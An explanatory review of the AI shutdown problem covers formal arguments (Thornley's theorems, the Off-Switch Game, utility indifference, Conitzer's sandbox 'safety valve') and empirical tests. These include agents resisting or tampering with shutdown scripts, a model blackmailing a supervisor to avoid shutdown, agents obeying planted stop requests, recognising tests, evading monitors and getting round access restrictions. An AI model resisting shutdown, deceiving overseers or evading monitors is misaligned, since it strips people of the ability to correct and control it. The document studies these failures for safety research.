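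Masking only the part after the stop may not help either. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that an agent whose trial ends early collects less reward, so the actions before the stop still get a lower total even if the developer switches off learning at that moment. It proposes moving the agent into a simulation when somebody interrupts it, where it can keep earning reward. For a software task, a developer could save the state at the stop, let a copy finish in an isolated environment and score the result. This takes extra computing time and requires reliable isolation.

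Some early endings should count as failures. If a customer needs an answer within ten minutes, an agent that takes an hour has failed. An operator's stop isn't evidence that the agent failed, so the training records should distinguish operator stops from missed deadlines. Even then, a model that loses points at every time limit might learn a general habit of avoiding whatever ends its runs. A developer could check this by training two copies of a model that differ only in how the code scores stopped attempts, then counting how often each interferes with a stop command.

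Even perfect scoring, which never penalizes an agent for being interrupted, would remove only the lessons that come from interruptions themselves. A language model trained this way may still read in its files that a shutdown is coming and work out what that would mean for its task.

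## Agents that plan ahead and their reasons to avoid shutdown

Suppose an agent is halfway through a report when it reads that an operator will switch it off at noon. It can work out that the shutdown would leave the report unfinished. If it chooses the action most likely to get the report finished, it has a reason to prevent the shutdown, even if nobody ever interrupted it during training.

An agent that plans ahead may avoid shutdown because it can't finish anything afterwards. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that the argument holds even if the agent is indifferent to its own existence.

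Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed the argument mathematically in 2021. In one of their examples, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. Only the rooms lead to further choices. In a simplified version, the agent can end up in any of six states, one of which is shutdown, and each state gets a random reward. Shutdown gets the highest reward only one time in six, so under most reward assignments the best plan is to avoid it.

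### Thornley's three theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) works out which agents this argument applies to. The aim is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In this work, an agent "prefers" an outcome if it reliably chooses it, whether or not it feels anything.

The First Theorem covers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Say these choices lead to a press 50%, 10% and 90% of the time. If the agent prefers to keep running, it will try to prevent the press. If it prefers shutdown, it will try to cause the press. Thornley proves this for any agent that meets six conditions:

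- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges an action by what it expects to do next.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.
- If it doesn't mind which of two outcomes happens, it doesn't mind a shift in their probabilities.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
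- It prefers a better chance of whatever it prefers.

This result would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem suggests that such agents are rare. Suppose an agent looks up facts and can find zero to five in either a short run or a long one. For runs of the same length, it prefers more facts. If it has no preference between three facts in a short run and two in a long one, then it prefers three facts in a long run to three in a short one. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run, at most six are ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30.

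This proof requires the first and fifth conditions above, plus completeness. If an agent with complete preferences prefers neither of two options, it values them exactly equally, so even the slightest improvement to one makes the agent prefer it.

The Third Theorem shows why an agent may tamper with the button even when doing so takes time or effort. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather find three facts today and three tomorrow than find three today and shut down tonight, and is patient enough to give up one fact today for two more tomorrow. It then prefers two today and five tomorrow to three today and a shutdown, so it will give up a fact today to stay on. An agent that prefers shutdown will make a similar sacrifice to bring it about. More patient agents will give up more, and patience is also part of what makes an agent useful.

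### The assumptions Thorstad finds missing

Thorstad asks whether such arguments support the fear that an AI system could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, because nobody managed to shut it down. He finds that they do so only with several further assumptions.

An agent may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes, and staying switched on may serve some of them while damaging others. We can't predict what it will do without knowing its goals and how it weighs them. A catastrophe would also ruin many goals that have nothing to do with safety. For example, an agent that books hospital appointments would fail at its task if a disaster killed the patients.

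The First Theorem also covers only an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. An urgent order to stop can change an agent's choice in a similar way, because the order is evidence that something is wrong. An agent that respects people's wishes may also want to avoid disobedience for its own sake, in which case it no longer meets Thornley's third condition.

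Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, doubts that developers can count on producing such an agent, for four reasons: developers may reward the wrong behaviour, the agent may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, nobody can yet check what it has learned, and it may start to work against its training partway through. Thorstad replies that an agent that sometimes disobeys is still very different from one that ignores an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

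Thorstad seems right that the theorems don't establish a risk of catastrophe. But operators will usually want to stop an agent for smaller reasons, such as wrong balances in a billing system, and the agent may see no sign of serious harm. Thorstad expects that even sceptics won't deny that some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations without substantial countermeasures.

### The Off-Switch Game

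How much a stop order should change an agent's plans depends on how sure it already is and how reliable the person giving the order is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this with a simple game. A robot tries to do what is best for a person, but doesn't know whether a certain action would help or harm them. It can:

1. act at once, bypassing its off switch
2. propose the action and wait, so that the person can allow it or switch the robot off
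3. switch itself off, which is worth 0

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. Then:

value of acting = 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 10(2*p* − 1)

value of deferring = 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10(*p* − *e*)

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect overseer | Defer to one who errs 20% of the time |
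|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

When its confidence in the action is 0.6, the robot does better by deferring, even to the overseer who errs, and it would give up as many as 2 points to repair a broken off switch. At 0.95, it would give up as many as 1.5 points to disable a working one. The two formulas are equal when *p* = 1 − *e*, so the robot should defer until its confidence in the action exceeds the person's reliability. A robot can pass that point just by learning more about what the person wants.

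Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a person who always decides correctly. A robot that is certain of what the person wants has no reason to defer to someone who sometimes decides wrongly. Not deferring is sometimes right. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

We can use the same numbers to see when a request will work as Thorstad expects. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the action is good and then receives a stop order from the overseer who errs 20% of the time. In 100 such cases, the overseer would wrongly stop a good action in 19 and rightly stop a bad action in 4. So 19 of every 23 stop orders would be mistakes, and the robot should still be about 83% sure that the action is good. But if a bad outcome were worth −100 instead of −10, the action would be worth about −9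 on average, and the robot should obey. Stop orders are therefore most persuasive when the possible harm is large, as in Thorstad's catastrophes, and least persuasive when a confident agent sees little at stake.

The robot may also be overconfident. If it is 95% sure when the evidence supports only 60%, it will act at once and get 2 on average, when it could have got 4 by deferring. Designers can't solve this by making the robot extremely unsure, because that makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

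Common training methods may make the overseer look less reliable than they are. Developers often show people two answers from a model and ask which is better, without letting them say that the two can't be compared. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a perfectly rational person who has to choose anyway may choose differently each time. The system treats this inconsistency as error, so it has less reason to defer to the overseer.

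In the game, the off switch is also the robot's only source of information about the person's wishes. If the robot could learn them in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide. The robot also defers only because it is working for the person. A robot trying to make as many paperclips as possible would have no reason to defer, because it would learn nothing from a stop order about how to make more.

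### Utility indifference

Other designs try to control only how an agent responds to shutdown, which could prevent much of the harm even if its other goals are wrong. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) argues that if an agent sought power in other ways but didn't resist shutdown, people could shut it down as soon as they noticed.

Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on safe interruptibility, proposed adding a correction to what the agent maximises. If the agent expects 100 points from running and 0 from shutdown, the correction gives it 100 points for shutdown. If it later expects 150 from running, the correction rises to 150. The agent then has nothing to gain by preventing or causing a press of the shutdown button. This breaks the first of Thornley's six conditions, because the value of shutdown depends on what the agent expects from running.

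The guarantee holds only if the agent maximises the corrected total and the correction always matches what the agent expects from continuing to run. If the correction were fixed at 100, the agent would have a reason to resist shutdown when it expected 150 from continuing and a reason to seek shutdown when it expected 50.

As with safe interruptibility, even a perfect correction gives the agent no reason to protect or repair the button. The agent also has no reason to include the correction in any sub-agents it creates. Thornley thinks the idea has some promise, but notes that earlier work found several ways these agents fail to be shutdownable.

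### Thornley's incomplete preferences

Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness. Someone in an ice cream shop may choose at random between pistachio and mint, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. The chips improve the mint without making it preferable to pistachio. Thornley wants agents to treat runs of different lengths like pistachio and mint, with no preference between them however good either is. The agents would still have preferences between runs of the same length.

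Thornley gives the example of an agent that wants only paperclips and has noticed that people want to shut it down. If it resists, it gives up one paperclip at the start but is more likely to keep running for longer.

| | Paperclips if the run is short | Paperclips if the run is long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

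An ordinary agent compares the average number of paperclips each option yields, and resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at both lengths, so the agent allows it. The main attraction of the design is that the agent does so even though its goal is useless to anybody.

Thornley proves that such an agent never gives up anything it values to change how long it runs. The proof assumes that every length remains possible whatever the agent does, and that the agent won't make sacrifices to shift probability between outcomes it has no preference between. Thornley argues that any competent agent will meet both conditions. The proof rules out resisting shutdown only if resisting always requires the agent to give up something it values.

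To train an agent this way, developers reduce its reward when it repeatedly chooses runs of the same length, and keep it from remembering its earlier choices. It then earns the most reward by choosing a length at random. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied the method to game-playing agents and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Thornley expects this method to be easier than training an agent not to resist shutdown, because "resisting" is a complicated idea. It includes avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user, but not by doing good work.

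Thorstad's main objection to this design is that the agent gives up too much reward, which he illustrates with one of the games that Cullen and colleagues use. A run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect both coins on the board. Thornley's agent chooses between the two lengths at random, however much the longer run is worth. If the long run yielded 100 coins and the short one yielded 1, Thornley's agent would average about 50.

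Thorstad compares this agent to a tax-dodger who reasons that he is better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, forgetting that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had already answered an objection of this form. Applied to taxes, the answer is that the dodger reasons badly because he would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. Thornley's agent has no such preference between running for a long time and running for a short time, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards.

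That defends the agent's logic, but its user still gets fewer coins. The loss may be acceptable if people are supposed to decide how long an agent runs, since they can extend a useful run themselves. Thornley also expects agents in real use to face uncertain run lengths, so they would work as if they couldn't affect how long they had. A robot that worked this way and counted a flat battery as shutdown wouldn't spend time recharging, so designers would need to define shutdown narrowly.

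### Absolute priority for stop commands

Benavoli and colleagues want an agent that never blocks a shutdown a person has ordered, never causes one nobody has ordered, and ranks its tasks the same way in either case. They prove that such an agent must prefer shutdown when the person wants it and prefer to keep running when the person doesn't.

The agent's preference for obeying a stop order also has to outweigh the value of the tasks it would give up. Suppose the agent gets 100 points for obeying and 30 for each task it completes. It would then score higher by ignoring the order if that let it complete four or more tasks. An infinite bonus for obeying would always outweigh the tasks, but the agent could no longer choose between tasks, because infinity plus 30 is no better than infinity plus 10.

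One proposal is for the agent to rank options by obedience first, and by their value for the task only if they are equally obedient. A dictionary orders words in the same way, using the second letter only if the first letters match. Under this ranking, no number of unfinished tasks can outweigh a stop order.

The mathematics guarantees obedience only if the agent has this ranking, and people's choices are an unreliable way to teach it. If the training data doesn't record whether the person wanted a shutdown, the system learns only which outcome people chose more often, and will then seek or avoid shutdown regardless of orders. Benavoli and colleagues suggest building in this ranking and using training only for the tasks, but they leave open how to do this in a real system.

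Absolute rules also work badly under uncertainty. An agent that obeyed "do not kill" without exception might refuse to drive, since any journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues think a stop order is clear enough to avoid most of this problem, provided something outside the agent can bring the system to a safe state. For example, an autopilot can disconnect if a qualified pilot is there to take over.

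A larger gap is that their model doesn't cover decisions over time. An agent could obey every order it receives and still hide a mistake today so that nobody orders a stop tomorrow. Until someone wants a shutdown, the agent prefers to keep running, and the First Theorem suggests it may act on that preference.

### Conitzer's shutdown-seeking agent

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes giving an agent shutdown as its main goal and helpfulness as its second. Designers would make shutdown hard enough that an agent without dangerous abilities can't achieve it and pursues helpfulness instead. An agent with dangerous abilities could achieve it and would shut itself down. Conitzer compares this to a safety valve that opens when the pressure gets too high.

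The design uses two sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach:

1. The agent works in an inner sandbox and communicates with people through a restricted channel.
2. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability also provides a way out. For example, it might open when anyone visits a certain website, so an agent that gained free access to the internet could get out at once.
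3. A simple, reliable off button sits just outside the inner sandbox.
4. An outer sandbox, as strong as the designers can make it, surrounds everything.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that, under four assumptions, nobody would ever create a dangerous agent this way. Suppose an agent is dangerous at level 10 on some scale of ability and can leave the inner sandbox at level 7. The first assumption is that the designers have provided such an early exit for every dangerous ability. The second is that they test an agent between the two levels, say at level 8, before they build anything stronger. The third is that this agent immediately leaves the sandbox and presses the button. The fourth is that the designers then stop building stronger agents. If the second assumption fails and they jump from level 6 to level 11, the agent may be able to break out of the outer sandbox before anyone is warned.

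Conitzer doesn't regard these assumptions as safe. An agent whose goal is shutdown might choose a destructive way to achieve it, or first create other AI systems to make sure it stays off. An agent whose goal is to press the button might find a way to press it without shutting down. Earlier training to complete every task could make the agent delay shutdown until it had finished its work. It might also misbehave on purpose so that people shut it down.

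The designers could undermine the scheme too. If the agent keeps shutting itself down, a company that wants its work may strengthen the inner sandbox each time, much as a plant's staff might bypass a trip that keeps interrupting production. People might also come to depend on an agent that works for years before it finds the exit and shuts itself down. Conitzer therefore recommends exits that an agent will either find immediately or never find.

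The designs differ in how the agent treats the button:

| Agent | Blocks a press? | Tries to cause one? | Repairs a broken button? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that prefers to keep running | Yes | No | No |
| Robot in the Off-Switch Game | Only if it is surer than the overseer is reliable | Switches itself off if the action looks harmful enough | Yes, if it would defer |
| Utility indifference | No reason to | No reason to | No reason to |
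| Incomplete preferences | Not if it costs anything | Not if it costs anything | Not unless its task requires it |
| Absolute priority | Not after a stop order | Not without an order | The model doesn't cover this |
| Shutdown-seeking | No | Yes | Yes, in order to press it |

### A spring and a trained preference

The spring in a shutdown valve pushes towards the closed position all the time, even while compressed air holds the valve open. Its force is roughly its stiffness multiplied by the distance it is compressed. Suppose a spring has a stiffness of 50 newtons per millimetre and is still compressed by 100 millimetres when the valve is shut. It then pushes with at least 5,000 newtons throughout the valve's movement. If friction and fluid pressure can oppose it with at most 3,000 newtons, the spring will close the valve with at least 2,000 newtons to spare. A technician can measure these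 forces, and a full test of the valve uses the same spring that must close it in an emergency.

The spring in a fail-safe device pushes just as hard when the plant's output is especially valuable. A 100-point bonus for obeying a shutdown command is less reliable, because the value of four tasks can outweigh it. Giving obedience absolute priority is meant to ensure that no number of tasks can outweigh it, but nobody can directly measure how strong that priority is in an agent.

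Researchers have to infer a trained preference from an agent's behaviour. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for example, offers a way to turn any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test. But an agent may behave well in every test and still have learned a different preference from the one its developers intended. Thornley raises this objection to training an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. We can't yet predict or explain these systems well enough to know that the dislike is sufficiently strong or covers every form of tampering.

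*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives a mathematical version of this worry. Suppose a reward function fits an agent's training and favours shutdown in some new situation. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to produces a new function that fits the training equally well. An agent with this new function will avoid shutdown if it gives enough weight to the future. If there are ten such states, there are ten altered functions. If the agent is equally likely to have learned the original or any of the altered ones, it will probably avoid shutdown.

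Thorstad rejects that last assumption. Somebody who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal one, and a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one. This is a good reason to expect that training will usually carry over to new situations. But an engineer needs to know how often it will fail to, and neither the theorem nor Thorstad's objection gives a figure.

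One advantage of a trained preference over a spring is that it is copied along with the agent. A spring can close only its own valve, and an expired licence can stop only the chips that need one. If an agent has copied itself to machines that its operator can't reach, the preference may be the only thing left that could make the copies stop. But if the preference is faulty, every copy will have the same fault.

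## Tests of whether language-model agents stop when told

Researchers have started ordering language-model agents to stop and counting how many obey. The share that obeys ranges from almost none to almost all, depending on the model, the wording of the order and how the agent is supposed to respond.

### A shutdown script between maths problems

Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), which he considers the most comprehensive so far. They tested agents built on thirteen models. Each agent worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the agent saw a warning that running the command again would start a script that shut the agent down. The researchers counted it as resistance if the agent still answered later problems.

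The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted in 67% of runs when told that shutdown came first even if it interfered with the task, and in 2% when told that shutdown took priority over all other instructions.

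Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same test and concluded that the model resisted shutdown to finish what it took to be its main job, rather than to preserve itself. The resistance vanished when the instructions made clear that shutdown had priority. According to Thorstad, it also vanished in three leading models when the researchers told them that a more capable system was about to replace them. An agent trying to preserve itself should have resisted more.

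This is good evidence that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance. But an operator whose agent keeps running has the same problem whatever the cause, and few operators will think of the one sentence that cut Grok 4's resistance from 67% to 2%.

### Risky actions under threat of shutdown

In one experiment, Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Critics of such tests often say that researchers build the scenarios to produce these results.

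*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar behaviour in a large set of ordinary workplace scenarios. Nobody in these scenarios asks for anything harmful, and the agent always has a safe way to deal with the situation. Each scenario was designed to tempt the agent into a risky action, and across 21 models, agents took that action 20.9% of the time. The figure was 15.8% in scenarios built around a threatened shutdown or restriction. Blackmail occurred in 0.3% of the scenarios that tested for it.

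The 15.8% counts actions such as lying or leaking private data when the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown. It doesn't measure how often agents refuse to stop, so it can't be compared directly with the 88% to 95% in the maths test.

Instructions also helped less here. Telling GPT-4.1 to avoid legally or ethically questionable behaviour lowered its rate of risky actions from 20% to 17%. The instruction prevented risky actions in about 8% of scenarios, but the model took new ones in about 5%. When GPT-4.1 only had to choose between the safe and the risky action, it chose the risky one 13.5% of the time, compared with 20% when it was acting as an agent, so asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for testing it.

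### Interrupting recorded tasks 63,000 times

Both of these studies needed specially written scenarios. *ShutdownMod*, published in October 2026, instead interrupts tasks that already exist:

1. The researchers take a record of an agent at work and cut it off at a random point.
2. They insert a request to stop, signed with the operator's secret key.
3. The model under test reads the record as if it had done the work itself. It can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a signature check.
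4. If it asks for a check, software reports whether the signature is genuine, and the model then gets one more chance to respond.

The third and fourth steps work slightly differently for recorded developer sessions, where the model runs inside a real coding tool and may produce several responses.

There were six kinds of request:

- a plain order to stop
- an emergency halt from a human overseer
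- a production failure that needs the agent's computing resources
- a shutdown signal from a scheduler
- a notice that the requesting team has cancelled the task
- a warning that the agent has used 95% of its budget, with an order to stop

Seven models each faced all six requests at ten points in each of 150 tasks, 50 from each of three collections, for a total of 63,000 tests. SWE-bench Verified contains software bugs to fix, Terminal-Bench 2 contains command-line tasks, and SWE-chat contains recorded sessions of developers working with a coding agent. The table gives the percentage of responses in which the model postponed or refused the shutdown, or tried to keep working. The last column also counts replies that did none of these things but still didn't register a stop, for example because they were empty or malformed.

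| Model | SWE-bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench | Terminal-Bench, no stop registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 6.1% | 11.7% | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 1.7% | 8.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 0% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 6.1% |

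The last column matters most to an operator. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 never defied a request to stop, but about one time in sixteen it failed to give the answer that would have stopped it. A harness that treated an unreadable answer as a stop would remove most of these failures without changing the model.

Compliance depended on the wording of the request, though no request had the highest failure rate everywhere. On Terminal-Bench, the seven models together failed to comply with 6.4% of scheduled shutdowns and 1.1% of task cancellations. Qwen failed to comply with 27% of the production-failure requests. Failure rates also varied with when the request came. DeepSeek's rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% in the first tenth of a task to 6.1% in the last tenth, while Qwen's on Terminal-Bench fell from 22% to 3%. A test that always interrupts at the same point could therefore miss most of the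 failures.

### The reasons agents gave

A separate model sorted the failures by the reason the agent gave, if it gave one.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request looks suspicious | 8% | 39% | 21% |
| The task comes first | 12% | 22% | 26% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14% | 5% | 8% |
| Agrees to stop, but chooses "postpone" | 2% | 0% | 19% |
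| Other | 12% | 10% | 18% |
| None given | 52% | 24% | 9% |

Some of these are reasonable. An agent should be suspicious of strange messages, although here it could have checked the signature and often didn't. Others look like the unfinished-task problem that theorists predicted. Kimi K3, for example, verified one scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had finished its fix but not submitted it. It treated a budget warning as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after the software had confirmed that the request was genuine.

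Some failures were closer to mistakes than to resistance. Qwen failed to carry out 18% of the plain stop orders on SWE-chat, its worst result there, and accounted for nearly all the models' failures on that request. In almost half of those failures, the agent agreed to stop but picked the wrong command.

The table doesn't show whether any agent was trying to preserve itself. The model that sorted the agents' stated reasons had no category for self-preservation, so it would have put such a reason under "other". An agent's stated reason may also differ from what caused its behaviour.

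### Genuine and planted requests

If an agent obeys every message telling it to stop, anyone who can edit a file it reads can switch it off, perhaps just before attacking the system it protects. *ShutdownMod* measured this vulnerability by hiding the overseer's emergency halt message in data files, code and database results that agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks. In these cases, the correct response was to keep working.

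The table compares these tests, which used planted stop requests, with tests that used genuine ones. Neither set included a signature check. Failing to obey a genuine request corresponds to a dangerous failure, and obeying a planted one corresponds to a spurious trip.

| Model | Genuine requests not obeyed, all six kinds | Genuine emergency halts not obeyed | Planted emergency halts obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
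| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 9 of 50 | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 0 of 50 | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23.0% | 2 of 50 | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0 of 50 | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 0 of 50 | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 0 of 50 | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7% | 0 of 50 | 12 of 32 |

Qwen and Gemini were at opposite extremes. Qwen never obeyed a planted request but failed to obey almost half of the genuine ones, while Gemini obeyed nearly all requests, including 26 of the 32 planted ones. *ShutdownMod* concludes that agents without a way to check a request can reduce one kind of failure only by increasing the other.

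The middle column makes this trade-off look less strict. All the planted requests used the emergency-halt wording, which most models always obeyed when it was genuine. With that wording, Fable 5 stopped for 48 of 50 genuine requests and only one of 32 planted ones, so it could usually tell them apart, presumably by where they appeared. But the sample of planted requests was small, and an attacker could disguise a request better.

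### How much the signature check helps

With the check available, Qwen's failure rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 47.5% to 26.1%, and Fable 5's from 23% to 6.1%, if empty and malformed replies count as failures both with and without the check. DeepSeek's rose from 6.7% to 28.5%, perhaps because the check made the required answer more complicated. *ShutdownMod* gives lower rates with the check for Qwen (11.7%) and Fable 5 (zero), which overstate the improvement because it counted empty and malformed replies as failures only in the tests without a check.

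No test combined planted requests with the check, so it is still unknown whether the check protects agents from them. It can't protect an agent that doesn't use it, and GPT-5.6 Sol stopped for almost all Terminal-Bench requests but asked for a check on only 7% of them. The harness could check every signature itself and pass on only genuine requests, so that the agent would never have to decide which ones are genuine. The agent would still need to treat a stop order in a file as just text.

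### What zero failures can prove

Fable 5 had no recorded instances of defiance in 3,000 tests on Terminal-Bench. If the tests were independent, we could be 95% confident that its true rate of defiance was below about 0.1%.

But the 3,000 tests came from only 50 tasks, with 60 requests in each. Something about a particular task, such as a strict deadline in its instructions, might make an agent defy many of the 60. If *m* is the number of tests per task and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a task, then *n* tests give roughly as much information as this many independent ones:

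*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Fable 5's results can't be used to estimate *ρ*, because there were no failures to cluster. DeepSeek's results on SWE-bench suggest how large *ρ* can be. Its failure rate was 3.6%, and 3,000 independent tests would have given an interval of about 2.9% to 4.3%. The published interval, which allows for clustering within tasks, is 1.5% to 6.2%, about three and a half times as wide. The 3,000 tests therefore gave only as much precision as about 240 independent ones.

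| Clustering within tasks | Equivalent independent tests | Upper limit after zero failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| As strong as DeepSeek's on SWE-bench | about 240 | about 1.2% |
| Complete | 50 | about 6% |

Kimi's failures on Terminal-Bench were barely clustered, so the first row may be close to correct for some models. Researchers could narrow the range by testing 3,000 tasks once each instead of 50 tasks 60 times each.

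Even then, the limit would apply only to similar tasks and the same six requests. In separate tests without signature checks, Fable 5 obeyed all 50 plain stop orders on SWE-bench but failed to obey 35 of 50 budget warnings on Terminal-Bench, so the first result alone would have been a poor guide to the second.

*ShutdownMod* also measures only what agents do after they are told to stop. An agent that hid its mistakes so that nobody wanted to stop it could still get a perfect score. Because the researchers blocked any commands the agents proposed, choosing "stop" shows that an agent gave the right answer, but not that a running process would have ended.

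### When the agent recognises the test

A proof test of a shutdown valve works because the valve behaves the same way in a test as in an emergency. But an agent that can tell a test from real use might obey a stop command only in the test.

Suppose an agent defies 2% of real stop requests but always obeys when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests. Its failure rate in tests will be 5% of 2%, or 0.1%. Running 3,000 tests would produce about three failures, and running three million would measure the 0.1% very precisely, but the real rate would still be twenty times as high. More tests reduce the random error but not the error caused by the agent recognising tests.

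Models often recognise tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. At the highest reasoning setting, 50.6% of samples contained written reasoning that Astra might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Written reasoning may also understate how often models recognise tests. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5, shows significant awareness of being tested and doesn't always express it in words.

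Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges, and in 60 of 499 runs it attacked systems outside its assignment. It attacked such systems in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute couldn't tell how much this affected its actions. If it attacked only because it thought nothing was real, the test overstated the danger. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 behaved slightly better when told that scenarios were simulated, taking risky actions in 75 of 400, compared with 85 when told that they were real. That difference could easily be chance.

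One solution is to make tests harder to recognise. *ShutdownMod* used two other models to rate how much each conversation looked like a test, from 0 to 1. The two benchmarks scored about 0.95 and 0.98. The SWE-chat sessions, which came from real developers, scored 0.43 before the shutdown request and 0.79 with it, so the request itself probably made them look much more like tests. Still, 0.79 is close to the 0.81 average for a separate set of real conversations. These ratings came from outside models, and the agents being tested may have responded to different cues.

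Operators can also collect evidence from ordinary use, where there is no test for an agent to detect. People often cancel tasks, for example when their plans change. If a company recorded how its agents responded to every cancellation, it would soon have thousands of results. Most would involve low stakes, so they would be weaker evidence of how an agent behaves when it has an unusually strong reason to continue. Events outside its planned alignment tests have already led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its August 2026 risk report attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

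### Asking an agent to stop and making it stop

*ShutdownMod* measures how agents respond to a request they can refuse. A harness can instead kill the process and revoke the agent's credentials, whatever the agent answers. A failure rate of 11.7% for requests does not measure how often that kind of stop would fail.

Requests are still useful, because a cooperative agent can finish or undo half-done work before it stops. The safest arrangement is to ask first and then stop the agent whether or not it complies. Suppose an operator asks 1,000 agents to stop, and the harness cuts off any still running after 30 seconds. If they failed to stop as often as Qwen did on Terminal-Bench with the signature check, about 260 would keep running until the harness cut them off.

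This works only if the agent can't interfere with the harness. In Schlatter's experiment, the agents had access to the shutdown script, and some tampered with it. An agent that stops when asked may still try to get round barriers. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped for 99.7% of requests on Terminal-Bench, but in a test by OpenAI it tried to get round a warning or access restriction in 64% of runs. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 19%. Most of these barriers were low-stakes, such as an "access denied" error, and none was a shutdown. But an agent that habitually looks for ways round barriers to finish its task may do the same with a shutdown.

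Someone also has to notice that an agent needs stopping. Perez recounts that Hugging Face noticed and stopped OpenAI's escaped agents in July 2026. OpenAI now monitors all internal use of Astra with tools and alerts people who can stop the work. But it found that Astra could sometimes evade these monitors when told to try. If that happened, nobody would know to send a request or use the harness.
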